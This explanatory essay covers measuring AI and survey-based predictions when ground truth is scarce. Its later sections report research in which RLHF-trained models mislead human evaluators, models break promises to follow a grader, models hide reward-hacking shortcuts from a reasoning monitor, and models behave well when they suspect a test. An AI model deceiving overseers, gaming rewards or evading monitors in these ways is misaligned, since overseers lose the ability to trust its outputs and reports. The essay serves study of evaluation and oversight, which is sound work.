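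The ranges only partly fix the problem, because a and b have to come from labelled cases. In this test they came from the same 1,000 responses, so the range was bound to contain the true value. Judges will probably do worse on harder material. If a and b could both be as low as 65%, the range would widen to 33–86%.

The formula can also show how much worse the judges would have to be to change a conclusion. For example, the claim that more than 40% of these responses are toxic holds as long as GPT-4 labels at least 73% of the harmless ones as harmless. A benchmark can show whether that accuracy is plausible, though the judge may still do worse on the real task.

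### Training on easy cases or with weak supervisors

If people can grade only the easier cases, they can train a model on those and hope that the training carries over to harder ones. A related approach, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a strong model on the hard cases themselves, using labels from a weaker, less reliable model. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. Burns and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) summarises their result as showing that the strong model can often outperform the weak one that supervised it. In both approaches, researchers hope that training brings out knowledge the stronger model already has.

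The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is 60% accurate and a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 75%, the student has gained 15 percentage points. If the same student would reach 80% when trained on true labels, the full gap is 20 points, and the student has recovered 75% of it.

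In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, search for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

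Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results on other tasks. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. A method the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, produced no significant improvement. The search also depended on a server that held the true labels and scored every attempt, because without those labels nobody could have told the agents which of their ideas worked.

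Choosing which weak labels to trust may help. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to do this using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. But Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data cannot generally show which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from. Comparing the supervisors' labels shows how their errors differ, but not an error they all share. If two supervisors estimate a village's wealth at 30 and 40, the difference is 10 whether the true value is 35 or 60.

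A few true labels can fill this gap. To weight five supervisors, researchers need to learn at most four unknown quantities, however large the student is. The proof covers only students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

The evidence on whether training on easy questions helps models answer hard ones depends on how researchers train the models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, based on which questions thousands of models had got right. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

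In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), by contrast, training on easier planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, transferred best, but accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

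This resembles the loss of accuracy when a model trained in Kenya estimates wealth in Ethiopia, except that a mapmaker can measure the distance between two places, and there is no agreed scale for difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, were mostly only weakly related to which questions were hard for models. A set of questions that experts can easily check may therefore include some that are hard for the model, and the difference in difficulty between that set and the real task may be larger or smaller than it looks.

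### Looking for consistency inside a model

Another approach uses no labels at all. Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out a model's own best judgment of what is true by looking for answers that fit together. One method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no".
2. Record the model's internal activations for both versions.
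3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability of being true, so that its two answers are opposite and confident.

If p_yes and p_no are the two probabilities, training tries to minimise:

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both is consistent but not confident, and the loss is 0.25. The weakness is that properties other than truth reverse between "yes" and "no", so a probe that detects which answer a left-wing reader would prefer could also reach a loss of zero.

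In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others under three conditions likely to arise in real tasks.

The researchers tested the effect of salient but irrelevant features by giving models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. In a separate test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

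**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. No unsupervised method achieved an AUC above 0.75 in separating safe computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached an AUC of 0.87 with one model, but 0.67 with a smaller one.

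The researchers mixed mathematics problems with questions of political opinion, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but the methods they tested were about equally confident about both. According to the researchers' own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

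Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined the search for consistency with training on easy labelled cases, hoping the labels would rule out irrelevant features. Separately, they combined the outputs of many probes, hoping that at least some tracked the truth. Both remedies sometimes helped, but no method performed reliably on any of the three challenges.

The tests used versions of Llama 3.1, which is old by late 2026, and did not let the models reason in writing before answering. They also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods, so other approaches might do better. An unsupervised probe doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers chose whichever end matched the real labels better, which gave the probe an advantage.

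Poverty researchers already use an unsupervised method of this kind. They build the wealth index with principal component analysis, without labels showing which households are rich. This works because the index includes only possessions and housing, so the main difference between households in the data is likely to be wealth. The same analysis of raw satellite images might mostly separate towns from countryside.

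Inconsistent answers from a model are more informative than consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a checker can see this without knowing arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they make the same error, so the fraction of pairs where this happens is a guaranteed minimum for how often both accept a false claim.

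Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, they also both accept the true claim. The checker can be certain of those 6 shared errors but can't detect the other 4, which look like correct answers. In tests on the models' written answers, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and method. The check is least useful for a model trained to be consistent, which will rarely contradict itself even when wrong. Similarly, a top-down population map always matches its census total, even if the census is wrong.

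### What benchmarks with hidden answers can establish

These experiments all used questions whose answers the researchers knew but hid from the method they were testing. Mapmakers do the same when they treat a surveyed country as if it had no survey. These tests can show that a method fails, as they did for unsupervised elicitation. They can also measure how often models share errors, or how quickly accuracy falls as questions get harder.

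A benchmark can't establish that a method works on questions nobody can answer, because every question in it has an answer that somebody found. Similarly, countries with surveys may differ from those where war has kept surveyors out. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could pass the usual benchmarks and then fail in use, with no labels to reveal the problem. They propose building benchmarks that include the difficulties expected in the real task. Passing such a benchmark is more convincing, but only for the difficulties researchers thought to include.

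Suppose experts can grade 70% of the questions that customers ask a company's AI system, and the system answers 90% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63%, if it gets all the other questions wrong, to 93%, if it gets them all right. A bigger benchmark of gradable questions would measure the 90% more precisely but would barely change this range. If the company assumes that the system is right on at least 60% of the questions nobody can grade, the range narrows to 81–93%, but the benchmark can't test that assumption.

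## When the people or models being scored adapt to the score

Using a score can change what it measures. Villagers do not change their roofs to suit a satellite model, but someone applying for a loan or aid can change how they use their phone if they know or guess what the lender or aid program is looking for. When developers train an AI system on a grader's verdicts, the training makes whatever the grader approves more common. A test of the score's accuracy from before anyone gained by scoring well may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

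Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, a problem now known as Goodhart's law. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives examples from poor and middle-income countries. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. The Indonesian case is especially troublesome for checking model estimates, because the ground truth usually comes from surveys.

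### An example with two phone habits

Suppose a lender wants to estimate four people's incomes and can use one of two phone habits.

| | Ann | Ben | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True income | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Calls received | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Texts sent, before the lender uses them | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Texts sent, once they affect loans | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

At first, the number of texts matches income exactly. Its R² is 1, compared with 0.80 for calls received, so the lender chooses texts. Ann and Carol find out and each send 6 more texts. The squared errors now total 72, and R² falls to 1 − 72/20 = −2.6. Calls received would still give 0.80, because they are harder to change when someone else has to make them.

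The lender's original test was sound, but neither of the stability assumptions from earlier sections still holds. Eight texts used to indicate an income of 8, and now they can also indicate an income of 2. Someone with an income of 2 used to send two texts and now sends eight. The estimates got worse because some people changed their habits more than others. If all four people had sent 6 more texts, the lender could have subtracted 6 and estimated their incomes as accurately as before.

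Retraining may not solve the problem. In the new data, the best straight-line fit of income to texts has an R² of only 0.10, so the lender switches to calls. Nobody then has a reason to send extra texts, so at the next retraining texts appear to predict income perfectly again.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found a cycle like this in a simulation with three habits. Each retrained rule had an average squared error of about 2 or less on its training data. Once the simulated people responded, the error was between about 1,100 and 8,400, and it had not settled after 1,000 rounds. A rule that allowed for the response had a higher error in training, 7.3, but an error of only 6.9 once people responded. The researchers chose settings for this simulation in which manipulation does a lot of harm. In simulations based on real phone data, retraining did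 nearly as well as the rule that allowed for the response after about four rounds, then started to get worse.

### Paying people to change their phone habits in Kenya

The same researchers tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones and offered them a new paid challenge each week. Average payouts were about the size of a typical phone-based loan in Kenya. There were three kinds of challenge:

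1. In control weeks, people received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their normal habits.
2. In other weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen rate for one habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it.
3. In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app judged from their phone use that they had a high income, for example, or were intelligent. Some saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings, while others knew only what the app was trying to guess.

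Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a secret rule for the same trait.

The second stage gave each habit a cost, which measures how hard it is to change:

change in habit = reward per action ÷ cost

The cost was about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.1 for receiving one. A reward of 1 cent per action should therefore lead to about 29 more texts a week, but only 2 more calls made and 1 more received. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change their habits found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

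An ordinary rule uses the weights that best fit people's normal habits, while the adjusted rule uses those that should fit best after people respond to them. In the example with four people, the lender could give texts a weight of 0.2 and calls a weight of 0.8. If a fifth of the reward leads to a fifth of the extra texts, Ann and Carol each send 1.2 more. R² is then 0.83, slightly better than for calls alone. On the original data, the same rule has an R² of 0.87 and texts alone have a perfect 1, so an ordinary test would have favoured texts alone.

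For income, the ordinary rule in Kenya added about 0.6 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.1 cents. It also dropped texts received and used evening texts, which people found somewhat harder to change.

The table shows the typical error in people's payments, averaged over income, intelligence and several other traits.

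| Rule | Normal habits | In use, rule secret | In use, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the adjusted version's error was 11% lower than the ordinary version's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised error by 23%, while replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed adjusted one raised it by only 9.3%. For income alone, the errors with disclosed rules were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

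Neither rule was accurate, because phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income among these people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the adjustment helps than that such rules are worth using. The researchers' model also greatly overestimated the manipulation, predicting an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule when it was disclosed. Its prediction for the adjusted rule, $4.02, was close.

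Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well over these few weeks, because people who didn't know it often changed their habits in the wrong direction. A real lender's customers have more time to work it out. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for several months and then took $30,000 in a day.

The adjustment requires more than an ordinary model does:

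- Researchers need ground truth and normal habits for a sample of people. If a rule is already in use, they have to vary it at random and work out what people would do without it, which makes the results depend more on their assumptions.
- They have to measure how easily people can change each habit. Asking 171 people to guess this gave costs with a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses improved the estimates of income but not of intelligence.
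- They have to assume how people respond to rewards. In Kenya, habits changed roughly in proportion to the reward, but less when the app charged people for a habit than when it paid them.

The Kenyan rules also used at most three habits each. The method would be much harder to apply to a language model's essay, because an essay has no short list of features that researchers could test one by one for how hard they are to manipulate.

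### Training on human approval

AI systems can adapt to a score without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more common. If raters approve some wrong answers because they sound convincing, training can make such answers more common too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave early evidence of models adapting to the score, using two models that are small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the correct ones. Training increased people's approval but hardly changed how often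 the models were right.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Yet some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests in training. The programming result is less direct than the others because there were too few human ratings to train on. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people checked them.

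A correction calculated before training can make this effect look like a gain in accuracy. Suppose 40% of a system's programs are correct, and reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. Accuracy is still 40% after training, but reviewers now approve 48% of the wrong programs, which raises overall approval to 61%. If the company corrects this figure using the old rates, it gets (61 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 62%, and would wrongly conclude that accuracy had risen by 22 points.

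### Models that side with the grader

Training can also make a model respond to what it has learned about the grader. This is hard to detect from its answers, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences, then gave both a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

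They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The researchers found a weaker version of the same trend for harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The method had also correctly identified whether each of three models had been deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership.

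This is good evidence that such training can make a model more sensitive to its grader. But the results come mainly from one run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they may not apply to models that have had safety training. The size of the trend also varied between tests. On the promise task, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than usual, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

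### Penalising only the shortcuts that a model mentions

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises those signs, a model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any released model, in which such a penalty affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused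 the fall in the first run.

Someone who counted only the model's mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Even a monitor that noticed every mention would have caught about 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and only 64% at the end. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the end, the monitor would find 64, and correcting for the original detection rate would give an estimate of only 72. The detection rate therefore has to be measured again after training.

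### Checks that can survive training

Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training rewarded a program for passing two simple tests, while the researchers measured correctness with an average of 34 tests per problem. Because training did not use the full set of tests, the researchers could see that approval had risen without a matching rise in correctness.

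A withheld check cannot catch errors that it and the training check both make. The evaluators' tests were new to the model, but they resembled the simple tests it had trained on, and wrong programs still passed. A check also becomes less useful if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing. If a company tries 20 flawed versions and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company should therefore keep a final check that it doesn't use to choose between versions.

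Developers can also collect a new validation sample after each round of training. In the earlier example, having experts grade 400 programs from the retrained system would give an accuracy estimate of about 40%, not 62%. But if the experts find the new errors as convincing as the reviewers did, they will report an improvement too. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way.

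A phone lender should likewise survey people after they have learned the rule, because their earlier habits no longer show how well it works. It would also help to keep the survey separate from loan decisions and tell people so. Otherwise they have a reason to give false answers, as the Indonesian census showed. If the lender changes the rule, it will need another survey, because people may respond again.

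Checking a random sample of cases guards against people or models behaving well only when they expect a check. Suppose 3% of an AI system's tasks look like tests, and it cheats on 1% of those but on 6% of the rest. A benchmark made up of similar tests would show a cheating rate of 1%, while a random sample of all the system's work would show about 5.9%. Drawing the sample from finished work is best, so that nothing about a task reveals in advance whether someone will check it.

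A random sample still covers only work that someone can grade. A model may behave well in every sampled case because it expects a grader everywhere, and the sample can't show what it would do without one. The model may also recognise special tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed the conflict between grader and user and chose the user because they took it for a test.

Developers can address the problem more directly by changing what they reward in training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of for winning approval, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. They could do this because every question already had a reliable answer, so the method is not available for work that nobody can grade reliably.
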